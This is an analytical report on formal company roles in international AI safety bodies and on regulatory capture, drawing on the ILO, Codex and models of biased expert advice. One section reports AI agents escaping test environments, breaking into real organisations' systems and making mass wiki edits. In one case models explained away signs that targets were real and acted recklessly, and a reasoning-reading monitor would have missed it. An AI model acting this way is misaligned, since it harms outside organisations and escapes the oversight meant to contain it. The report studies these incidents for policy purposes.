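# Formal roles for companies in international AI safety bodies and the risk of capture

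## How companies take part in international bodies

International bodies write common rules for products such as food additives, aircraft and medicines. Rule-writers need to know how these products work and where they fail, and the companies that make them hold much of that knowledge. Many bodies therefore give companies a formal role, meaning a right to take part that is set out in the body's own rules. This right may only let companies observe meetings, or it may include a vote. Companies can use such a role to improve the rules with what they know, but also to bend them in their own favour.

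On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026). They are withholding their methods. Other governments depend on what the two companies and the US government choose to tell them about what these models can do.

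The gap in knowledge goes well beyond this case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, finds that outsiders often do not know what developers know about training data, safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also use internal systems more capable than any available to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator must know a system's computing power, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but cannot compel a company to reveal them until it has done so. Even where a law does cover internal models, as California's SB 53 does, it may leave open which facts a developer should disclose, a gap that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose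 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) tries to fill. National and state regulators face these problems even though they can enforce the law through the courts, while an international body usually has no power over a company at all.

Three groups outside government have a claim to take part in AI rule-making. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Civil society consists of organised groups outside government and business, such as consumer, labour and human rights organisations. Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and some of them work inside the labs. All three contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. A team of more than 30, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote it, and 18 companies and some 30 civil society organisations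 reviewed a draft. These categories are not strict, since the report's civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

No AI body is old enough to show how company roles turn out over decades, so the best evidence comes from other fields, mainly from two older organisations.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, has written international standards on work since 1919. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the yearly conference, and each delegate has a vote.

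The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) run jointly, writes international standards for food safety and quality. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Who we are*. Food companies take part in its meetings but cannot vote.

The ILO and Codex both depend on businesses for practical knowledge, but for decades employers' delegates have had a vote at the ILO while businesses have had none at Codex. Companies also face different opposition in the two bodies. The ILO matches each employers' delegate with a workers' delegate who has the same voting power, while the Codex rules don't guarantee that a consumer group will be in the room. The comparison is useful, but labour and food differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence of what these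 rules cause.

### Seven roles, in order of power

*Privatising International (Organizations) Law* (Durkee, 2026) lists observers, delegates, stakeholders, funders and partners among the channels through which companies now work in international organisations. A finer scale is more useful for judging the risk of capture, because that risk depends on what each channel lets a company do. The scale in the table runs from no role at all to ownership of the body that writes the rules.

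| Role | Sees drafts | Speaks | Proposes text | Votes | Sets the agenda | Pays staff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | once public | no | no | no | no | no | UN trade law commission, for single companies |
| Written consultation | yes | no | in comments | no | no | no | *International AI Safety Report* |
| Observer | yes | when the chair invites it | in written papers | no | no | no | Codex |
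| Member of a national delegation | yes | for the country | through the government | when standing in for the delegate | through the government | no | Codex, UN climate talks |
| Expert in a personal capacity | helps write them | yes | yes | on the findings only | rarely | no | FAO/WHO scientific panels |
| Voting member | yes | yes | yes | yes | jointly | no | ILO |
| Owner or funder | owner: yes | owner: yes | owner: yes | owner: yes | yes | yes | International Accounting Standards Board, WHO |

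International bodies that exclude companies rarely shut them out completely. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model commercial laws, does not seat individual companies. Susan Block-Lieb, a law professor who observed its insolvency group for about twenty years, explains in the panel transcript *Who Governs the Global Commons?* (2026) that everyone in the room must belong to a delegation. But the International Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations send delegations, so an industry can present an agreed position even though a single company cannot argue its own case.

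In a written consultation, a company comments on a draft and the drafters decide what to do with the comments. For the *International AI Safety Report*, industry reviewers read the same consolidated draft as the senior advisers and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt. A lab could point out a mistake about its own models, but it could not hold up the report over wording it disliked.

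Observers at the Codex Alimentarius Commission receive all working papers in advance, may circulate their written views unabridged, and may join the discussion when the chair invites them, but they cannot vote. The Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) sets out these rights and the principles that govern observer status. An applicant must have members and activities in at least three countries, a test that suits an association better than a single firm, so companies take part through associations. These include the International Special Dietary Foods Industries, whose members include makers of infant formula, and CropLife International, which represents pesticide and seed companies. Codex classes both as "non-governmental organisations", a category that also includes consumer groups and covers 171 of the 246 observers on the Commission's *Observers* page.

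A company can gain more than observer status, without any change in a body's rules, if a government puts the company's staff on its national delegation. Codex delegations typically include people from industry, according to *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, and each country's policy determines who may join. A delegation has one vote, and *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* adds that any member may have the right to cast it when standing in for the country's delegate. The same person attending as an industry association's observer might have to wait for the chair's invitation to speak. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* found that more than 40% of participants at the 2019 meeting of the Codex committee on nutrition and special dietary foods came from industry, either inside government delegations or as observers.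 Attendance does not measure influence, however, and a company employee on a delegation is supposed to follow the government's instructions. Company representatives have also spoken for states at UN climate conferences.

Experts who serve in a personal capacity sit on a committee for what they know and represent neither a government nor an employer. The scientific panels that advise Codex work this way. Strictly speaking, the role belongs to the scientist and not the company, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule may exclude the scientist too. Where the rules do admit company staff, those staff help draft the finding that negotiators later take as their starting point, so this report ranks the role above a seat on a delegation. The ranking is open to dispute, since an expert cannot vote on the standard itself and may disagree with the employer.

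The ILO is the clearest example of an international body that gives employers a vote. The International Organisation of Employers, which serves as secretariat to the employers' side, describes the ILO in *What is the ILO?* as the only UN agency with governments, employers and workers in its governance structure. Employers hold their vote as a group, not as individual companies. Some newer bodies also include private actors in their leadership, such as Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

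At the top of the scale, the private party owns or funds the rule-making body. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) gives an example of each. Professional accounting associations from ten countries set up the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. An owner like this can choose the staff, the agenda and the text before any government has a say. By 2012 the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation was giving the WHO more money than any member state except the United States, nearly all of it for projects the foundation had selected, which let it influence the WHO's work without a vote. The foundation is a charity, but funding from a company would work the same way.

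### Formal roles and lobbying

Lobbying is trying to influence a body's decision without any right to do so under its rules. Under Codex's principles, observer status is the only formal relationship a non-governmental organisation can have with it, and all other contact is informal.

Food companies use both routes at once. *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* describes strong industry lobbying of national governments, alongside observer seats and places on delegations as technical advisers. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* describes the national efforts as less visible, which is probably the most important difference in practice. A company with a formal role appears on the participant list and leaves papers on file, and the body can take the role away. Researchers could work out industry's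 share of a Codex meeting because its representatives had to register, but they have no such record of phone calls to a ministry.

Shutting companies out of a meeting may therefore remove only the part of their influence that the public can see. The two routes also overlap, because a company gets a formal seat on a national delegation by dealing with its own government. The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 went through a national government too, and the two labs mention no international body in their account of it.

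### States decide who gets in

Access for private actors has become normal. Daugirdas cites an estimate by the political scientists Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito that 56% of international organisations offered them some form of access in 1990 and more than 90% did two decades later. Durkee distinguishes two reasons for granting access, a logic of representation and a logic of production. Under the first, outsiders should take part because the rules will bind them and the body should answer to them. Under the second, they should take part because their help improves the work. Companies usually have the stronger claim under the logic of production, and civil society under the logic of representation.

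Daugirdas argues that states remain in charge because private actors can take part only when states allow it. Governments differ a good deal in what they allow. Tallberg and colleagues found that the best predictor of an organisation's openness was how democratic its member states were on average. Developing countries have been warier than rich ones, and at the WHO they led the push for a framework regulating its dealings with companies, foundations and other private actors. Authoritarian governments may exclude civil society but still welcome business. China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to join international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held more than 30% of the leadership positions in the technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union.

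States also take back power they have given to private organizations. The accounting board drew criticism for lacking non-commercial members and accountability, and it now answers to a monitoring board that states control. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because officials objected to the company's limits on how its AI could be used.

These cases show that governments decide whether companies can take part, but they are weaker evidence of how much a company achieves once it is inside. Daugirdas grants that the presence of private actors is easier to demonstrate than their impact. Companies also lobby the governments that decide whether to admit them. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so the terms on which frontier labs enter any international body will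 depend heavily on those two governments.

### One company, several functions

An international AI body could assess the science, set standards, test models and enforce rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight possible functions, including building consensus on risks, setting safety norms and monitoring compliance. Four of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so lab staff were helping to design the options before any such body existed. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for such bodies into seven models. Some of these, such as joint research and the sharing of benefits, have little to do with rule-making.

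Ho and colleagues treat audits and evaluations as part of monitoring compliance. This section covers testing separately because it requires access to the model, which only the developer can provide unless it has published the model. A lab can therefore stop a test by refusing access to an unreleased model, whereas refusing to comment on a scientific report only deprives the writers of some information.

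A company's role can differ from one function of an international body to another. In food regulation, industry associations speak as observers in the committees that draft Codex standards, a separate FAO/WHO programme provides the scientific advice, and national governments handle enforcement. An AI body could similarly accept a lab's written comments on a scientific assessment, require the lab's engineers to help with tests, admit an industry association to standards meetings as an observer, and exclude companies from decisions about whether one of them has broken a rule.

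## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts steadily bend the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. A bad rule that companies did nothing to bring about does not count, and neither does a rule that companies wanted and that also serves the public. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a food company captures Codex if it correctly tells a committee that no laboratory can measure a proposed limit and the committee changes the limit. A definition this broad cannot separate the benefits of giving companies a formal role from the dangers.

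### Why industries seek regulation

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas a common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although other writers now treat the article as the founding text.

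Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and price controls. Control of entry can be worth more than a subsidy, because an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. By his account, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry. Refiners preferred the quotas to avoid sharing the cash with new refineries.

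His main evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so railways had less to fear from trucks), and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

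ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's explanation of why voters tolerate regulatory capture to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers each gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbying, while the cost is spread over millions of consumers, who have little reason to find out about the rule or organise against it.

The imbalance can be worse internationally. In *The Politics of Global Regulation*, a collection of case studies, Mattli and Woods (2009) argue that powerful firms can capture rule-making most easily at the global level. They say a rule-making body needs open meetings, fair procedures and oversight to resist capture. The people harmed by a bad rule must also know about the harm, find allies with money and expertise, and agree on what they want instead. If nobody informed and organised argues the other side, firms can get their way even in an open meeting. Codex runs that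 risk because its rules, unlike the ILO's, do not guarantee an opposing side. Mattli and Woods do not treat capture as inevitable, and they include cases where global rules improved in human rights, shipping safety and finance.

### What counts as proof

Stigler recommended finding out who gained from a rule and inferring that it existed to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that anyone using this method will find capture everywhere because, as the economist Roger Noll had already observed, every rule moves money from some people to others.

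They give examples of earlier writers alleging capture on little evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records Olney's prediction, not what the regulator did. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain from a shortage. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, report that historical research found no sign of improper pressure from the broadcasters. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

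Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry not only had a motive but acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers weak rules as well as strict ones. Stigler worried about incumbents who use regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, is probably more common today.

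The standard is very hard to meet, and New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly, as perhaps the closest to meeting it. The Board admitted no new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, but they find proof that the airlines caused this elusive. Requiring intent may lead researchers to miss some real cases, a risk Carpenter and Moss accept because they consider false accusations far more common. Researchers are likely to miss more cases when companies keep their internal discussions secret, as AI companies mostly do, so a failure to prove capture in such an industry is weak evidence that none took place.

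Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if a rule's benefits to society, minus its ordinary costs and the loss from capture, still exceed the level at which the rule is worth having, and strong if they fall below it. If that level is zero, a weakly captured rule is still better than no rule, so it makes sense to repair it. Only strong capture justifies scrapping the rule or replacing the regulator. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare, at least among the American agencies that most of the book's chapters examine.

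### Four things that resemble capture

Influence is the broadest of the four. A company has influence if the rule would have been different without its involvement, whether the difference was good or bad. All capture involves influence, but influence alone does not show capture, because an international body gives companies formal roles so that they can influence its rules.

A company persuades regulators honestly when it gives them relevant information and does not slant it by leaving things out. A useful check is whether the regulators would still agree with the company if they knew everything it knows and had heard its best-informed critic. A company fails this check if it tells only part of the truth, for example by presenting the tests its model passed and omitting the others. Moss and Carpenter caution, citing a chapter by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, that in a complex field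 regulators who serve the public faithfully may still seem to favour industry, because only industry can give them the information they need.

Shared belief is harder to classify as capture. Officials who trained with company staff, or who meet them every month, may come to see problems as the companies do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. The officials may sincerely believe they are serving the public, and the companies may have done nothing to convert them. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms set out to shape opinion for their own gain and the public suffered for it. Shared belief can do just as much damage without such a campaign, but a ban on lobbying would not address it. It needs a different remedy, such as recruiting officials from other backgrounds.

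Deadlock leaves an old rule in place because the parties cannot agree on a new one, as in the ILO's dispute over the right to strike. Companies may benefit from a deadlock without having caused it. Carpenter and Moss discuss an American limit on cotton dust in factories, which large firms stopped trying to change once they had met it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that these firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, broad public support or a political system that makes any change difficult. Deadlock becomes capture if an industry deliberately creates it to block a rule that the public interest required.

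### A test in four steps

The evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for, together with these look-alikes, gives a test that anyone can apply to a disputed rule:

1. State what the public interest requires, without reference to who gained from the rule.
2. Show that the rule departs from it, by comparison with an alternative that was available.
3. Show that companies acted to bring about the departure, and that their action worked.
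4. Rule out other causes.

In a hypothetical case, an international AI body adopts a standard that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to spend $40 million on safety tests before each release. Only three of the twenty companies that make such models can afford the tests. All three had observers in the drafting group and supported the standard.

The public interest has to be defined by something other than the complaints of those who lose from a decision. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to define it by the settled will of voters or by welfare economics. An international body has no electorate of its own, so its founding mandate is a better starting point. That mandate might be, for example, to stop AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, without burdening developers more than that aim requires.

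The price of the tests does not show that the standard departs from the mandate. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can favour large firms and still do good on balance. American drug companies, for example, must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and an established firm can bear that cost much more easily than a small one. The question for the AI standard is whether something cheaper would have protected the public as well. Suppose independent researchers have shown that only five of the twenty companies have models that could seriously help a weapon-maker, and that a $1 million screening test reliably identifies them. Making the other fifteen pay for the full tests then adds almost no safety and drives most of them out of business. But if the screening test misses dangerous models, the expensive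 standard may be right, and the accusation of capture fails here no matter how much the three companies profit.

The companies' conduct also provides some evidence. An early draft included the screening test. The next draft left it out, after the three companies submitted a joint paper asking the body to remove it. Minutes in which the drafters gave that paper as their reason would be stronger evidence, and an internal company message welcoming the end of cheap competition would be stronger still. *Law Proofing the Future* alleges similar conduct in the real industry, claiming that large technology firms promote standards modelled on their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. In the invented case, though, the companies may honestly have distrusted the screening test.

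The screening test may have been deleted for other reasons. Two governments may have asked for it before the companies did. Safety researchers may have warned that a model could hide its abilities during a short screening. The drafters may have run out of time to write two sets of tests. To judge whether the test would have survived if the three companies had stayed silent, an investigator would check the dates of the submissions and the reasons each delegation gave.

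If the accusation passes all four steps, it establishes that the companies bent one standard. Showing that they captured the whole body would require a pattern across several decisions. The remedy depends on the size of the damage. Suppose the standard prevents $500 million of harm a year and has ordinary costs of $200 million. If deleting the screening test causes an additional loss of $100 million, the standard is still $200 million better than nothing, and the body should put the test back. If the loss is $350 million, the world would be $50 million better off without the standard.

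### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities or civil society, and the researchers did not contact anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture and which mechanisms from a list companies were using. The final list had 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine.

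Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Most feared that rules would be too weak or absent, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That is a fair objection to applying Stigler's theory to the largest models, but not to smaller developers. The invented standard hurts them because it applies to every general-purpose model.

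These interviews took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could not describe how companies behave towards a regulator with real powers. Wei and colleagues also warn that capture in international institutions may look very different.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studies capture through published news. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss reports on AI regulation, and the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They then applied the list to 100 articles, of which 25 came from a collection the experts had put together and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the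 AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

They identified 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. The most common categories were influence over debate and knowledge, and evasion of the law. Two researchers read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so the final labels are judgements that another team might not reproduce.

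The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' own selection and in 3% of the Reuters sample. Reuters reporters may have written less about lobbying because it usually takes place in private, so neither figure measures how much lobbying occurs. Several items on the list, such as "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", describe things companies say in public and may have no effect on any rule. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, and that their results do not show a link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list is a good guide to where an investigator should look, but the count of 249 cannot by itself show that capture is an emergency.

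Interviews can reveal private dinners and personal connections that leave no public record, though readers cannot check anonymous accounts, and a small, hand-picked group cannot show how common a practice is. News reports can be checked and dated, but they cover only what journalists learned and thought worth printing. Both methods help assess the companies' conduct in the third step of the test, but neither compares a rule with a better alternative or shows what would have happened without the companies.

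In a third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related consultations by US federal agencies and extracted the sources that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. This runs counter to some scholars' fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, and the study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. However, it counted citations without judging their quality or tracing their effect on the final rules, and companies with direct access to officials may not need to cite evidence in public comments.

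### Capture as a complaint from the losing side

Campaigners and companies that lose an argument over a rule have an obvious reason to accuse the winners of capturing the regulator, because the accusation makes a policy disagreement look like misconduct. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture in the AI debate, citing a 2021 study by L. Adler of how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. An AI company that opposes a testing rule can likewise call it a plot by larger rivals, regardless of whether the rule improves safety.

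The objection is strongest where people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and preventing harm. Someone who puts innovation first may sincerely see capture in a strict standard, just as someone who puts safety first may see it in a lax one.

The test cannot settle such disagreements, but it requires the accuser to state a goal that others can dispute, and it separates that dispute from the factual question of what the companies did. If a critic would have called both the strict standard and the lax one capture, no evidence could refute the accusation. Companies also need to make claims that evidence could refute, because they can just as easily dismiss a well-documented complaint as resentment from the losing side.

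## What companies know and when their advice can be trusted

To decide whether a company improved a standard or bent it, an investigator needs a way to judge the standard's technical quality, meaning how well it does its job. A good standard rests on an account of the danger that fits the evidence, can be followed by the people it covers and measured by inspectors, and has the effect it aims at. A standard can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a rule that every AI developer must publish a safety policy is easy to follow and check, but it may not prevent a single accident. Technical quality doesn't cover whether the aim is worth pursuing, which is a political question.

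Companies can give useful advice because they see their products fail before anyone else does, know which measurements are reliable, and can see whether a safeguard keeps working in use. Food safety assessors depend on company data for the same reason. But a company that calls a test unworkable may only mean that the test is expensive, and outsiders often cannot tell the difference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic knew

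The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 shows that companies can hold safety information that outsiders lack. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs and using websites. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

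OpenAI's other cases came out more slowly. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, which became public when outside researchers documented them. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the responsible agency on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Researchers had meanwhile found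 attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including one on the University of New Mexico (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026).

The companies' records are relevant to every part of technical quality. In July Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins mostly on a faulty setup. Its instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By September Anthropic had re-run the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. It concluded instead that the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had acted recklessly to finish the task. A body that trusted the July account would have written rules for test networks and ignored the models' behaviour, so its standard would not have fitted the evidence.

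Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Labs could fully comply with a standard requiring such monitors and still fail to prevent the harm. The records also help in judging whether a rule is workable. The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, so a rule that applied only to labs would not cover everyone who has to carry it out.

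Few rules force companies to share such records. OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. But these reports go to the authorities, not the public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. Even when incidents are made public, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that many accounts included too little information, which made the incidents harder to grade and interpret.

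### Advice from one interested expert

A body that needs this knowledge could ask the companies for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed expert with different goals when the decision-maker cannot check what the expert says.

Suppose an international body has to choose a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, scored from 0 to 1, and any AI system that scores above it must have extra safeguards. A lab knows the right threshold, while the body knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the threshold is too low, harmless systems must have safeguards they don't need, and if it is too high, dangerous systems can go without safeguards they do need. The body's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold it chooses and the right one. The lab's loss is calculated the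 same way, except that the lab wants a threshold higher than the right one by an amount b, its bias. If the body ignores the lab, its best choice is 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The lab cannot usefully report the exact number. If the body believed the lab's exact figures, a lab with a bias of 0.2 would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.4. The body would learn to subtract 0.2, the lab would add more, and the figures would no longer be informative.

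Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose the lab says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the truth lies below or above a cut-off x. After "low" the body picks the middle of the low range, x/2, and after "high" it picks the middle of the high range, (1 + x)/2. When the truth lies exactly at the cut-off, the lab must like both choices equally, or it would shift the cut-off in its own favour. Its ideal threshold, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them, so x = 0.5 − 2b.

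At a bias of 0.2 the cut-off is 0.1, so "high" covers everything from 0.1 to 1. The lab therefore tells the body little, and the expected loss falls only from 0.083 to about 0.061. At a bias of 0.05 the lab can credibly distinguish three ranges, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the loss falls to about 0.016. At 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, so "high" covers the whole range and the advice carries no information. These figures are for the most informative advice possible at each bias. The body can do worse, since it may end up ignoring a lab that has no reason to speak carefully.

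The lab says nothing false in any of these cases. Its bias makes its advice vague, so a regulator who looks only for lies will miss the problem. The vagueness also hurts the lab. At a bias of 0.2, its expected loss is about 0.101, compared with 0.04 if the body always knew the truth and set the right threshold. A lab that does not yet know what its tests will show therefore has a reason to accept outside checks, because they make its later advice believable. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

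### Letting the expert decide

The body could also let the lab decide. The lab would use everything it knows, but it would always set the threshold too high by b, giving the body a loss of b squared. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker should prefer delegation over asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the threshold example, the body's expected losses are as follows.

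| Lab's bias | Body ignores the lab | Body consults the lab | Lab decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Letting the lab decide is the best of the three options when the lab's bias is below about 0.29. Above that, the body does better by ignoring the lab and guessing.

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A lab that faces a veto proposes what the body will accept, so its proposal reveals less of what the lab knows.

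Dessein also found that a decision-maker should sometimes hand control to an intermediary. In the example, suppose the lab's bias is 0.3 and the body passes the decision to an official who prefers a threshold 0.15 above the right one. Because the official is closer to the lab than the body is, the lab can credibly tell the official whether the threshold should be low or high. The body's expected loss is about 0.066, which is lower than if it ignored or obeyed the lab. Some sympathy with industry can therefore make officials better informed. The right amount is hard to achieve, though, because officials who came to share the companies' outlook completely would decide exactly as the lab would.

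### Rival experts and checkable facts

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the problem to two experts. They found that consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if their biases are opposed.

The threshold example shows why. Suppose the body must choose between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The better choice is 0.4 if the truth lies below 0.5, and 0.6 if it lies above. A lab with a bias of 0.2 prefers 0.4 only when the truth is below 0.3. A consumer group with an equal bias in the other direction prefers 0.4 whenever the truth is below 0.7. If both recommend 0.4, the truth must be below 0.3, and if both recommend 0.6, it must be above 0.7, so whenever they agree, their recommendation is right. When they disagree, the truth lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A second lab with the same bias would add no information,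 because both labs would recommend 0.6 in exactly the same cases, including some where 0.4 is better.

Opposed experts are useful only if their biases are not too extreme. With biases of 0.6 in each direction, the lab would always recommend 0.6 and the group always 0.4, whatever the truth. In an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) concluded that a "cabinet of extremists is of no value".

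Even experts with opposing interests do not reveal the whole truth if each speaks only once. Krishna and Morgan showed that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can lead them to reveal it. This is an argument for international bodies to let companies and their critics answer each other's submissions, instead of collecting a single round of comments.

Crawford and Sobel, like Krishna and Morgan, assume that nobody can check the experts' claims. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied what happens when parties may withhold facts but the decision-maker can check whatever they disclose. Suppose a body knows that a lab ran ten safety tests. If the lab publishes seven passes, the body should assume that the other three were failures. A lab with only two failures would then publish all eight passes to avoid looking worse than it is, so the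 body learns the true results even without a rival expert.

This works only if the decision-maker is shrewd and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally make up for a decision-maker who lacks these qualities, although sufficiently opposed interests can. Australian officials could not infer anything from OpenAI's silence over the summer because they did not know there had been an incident.

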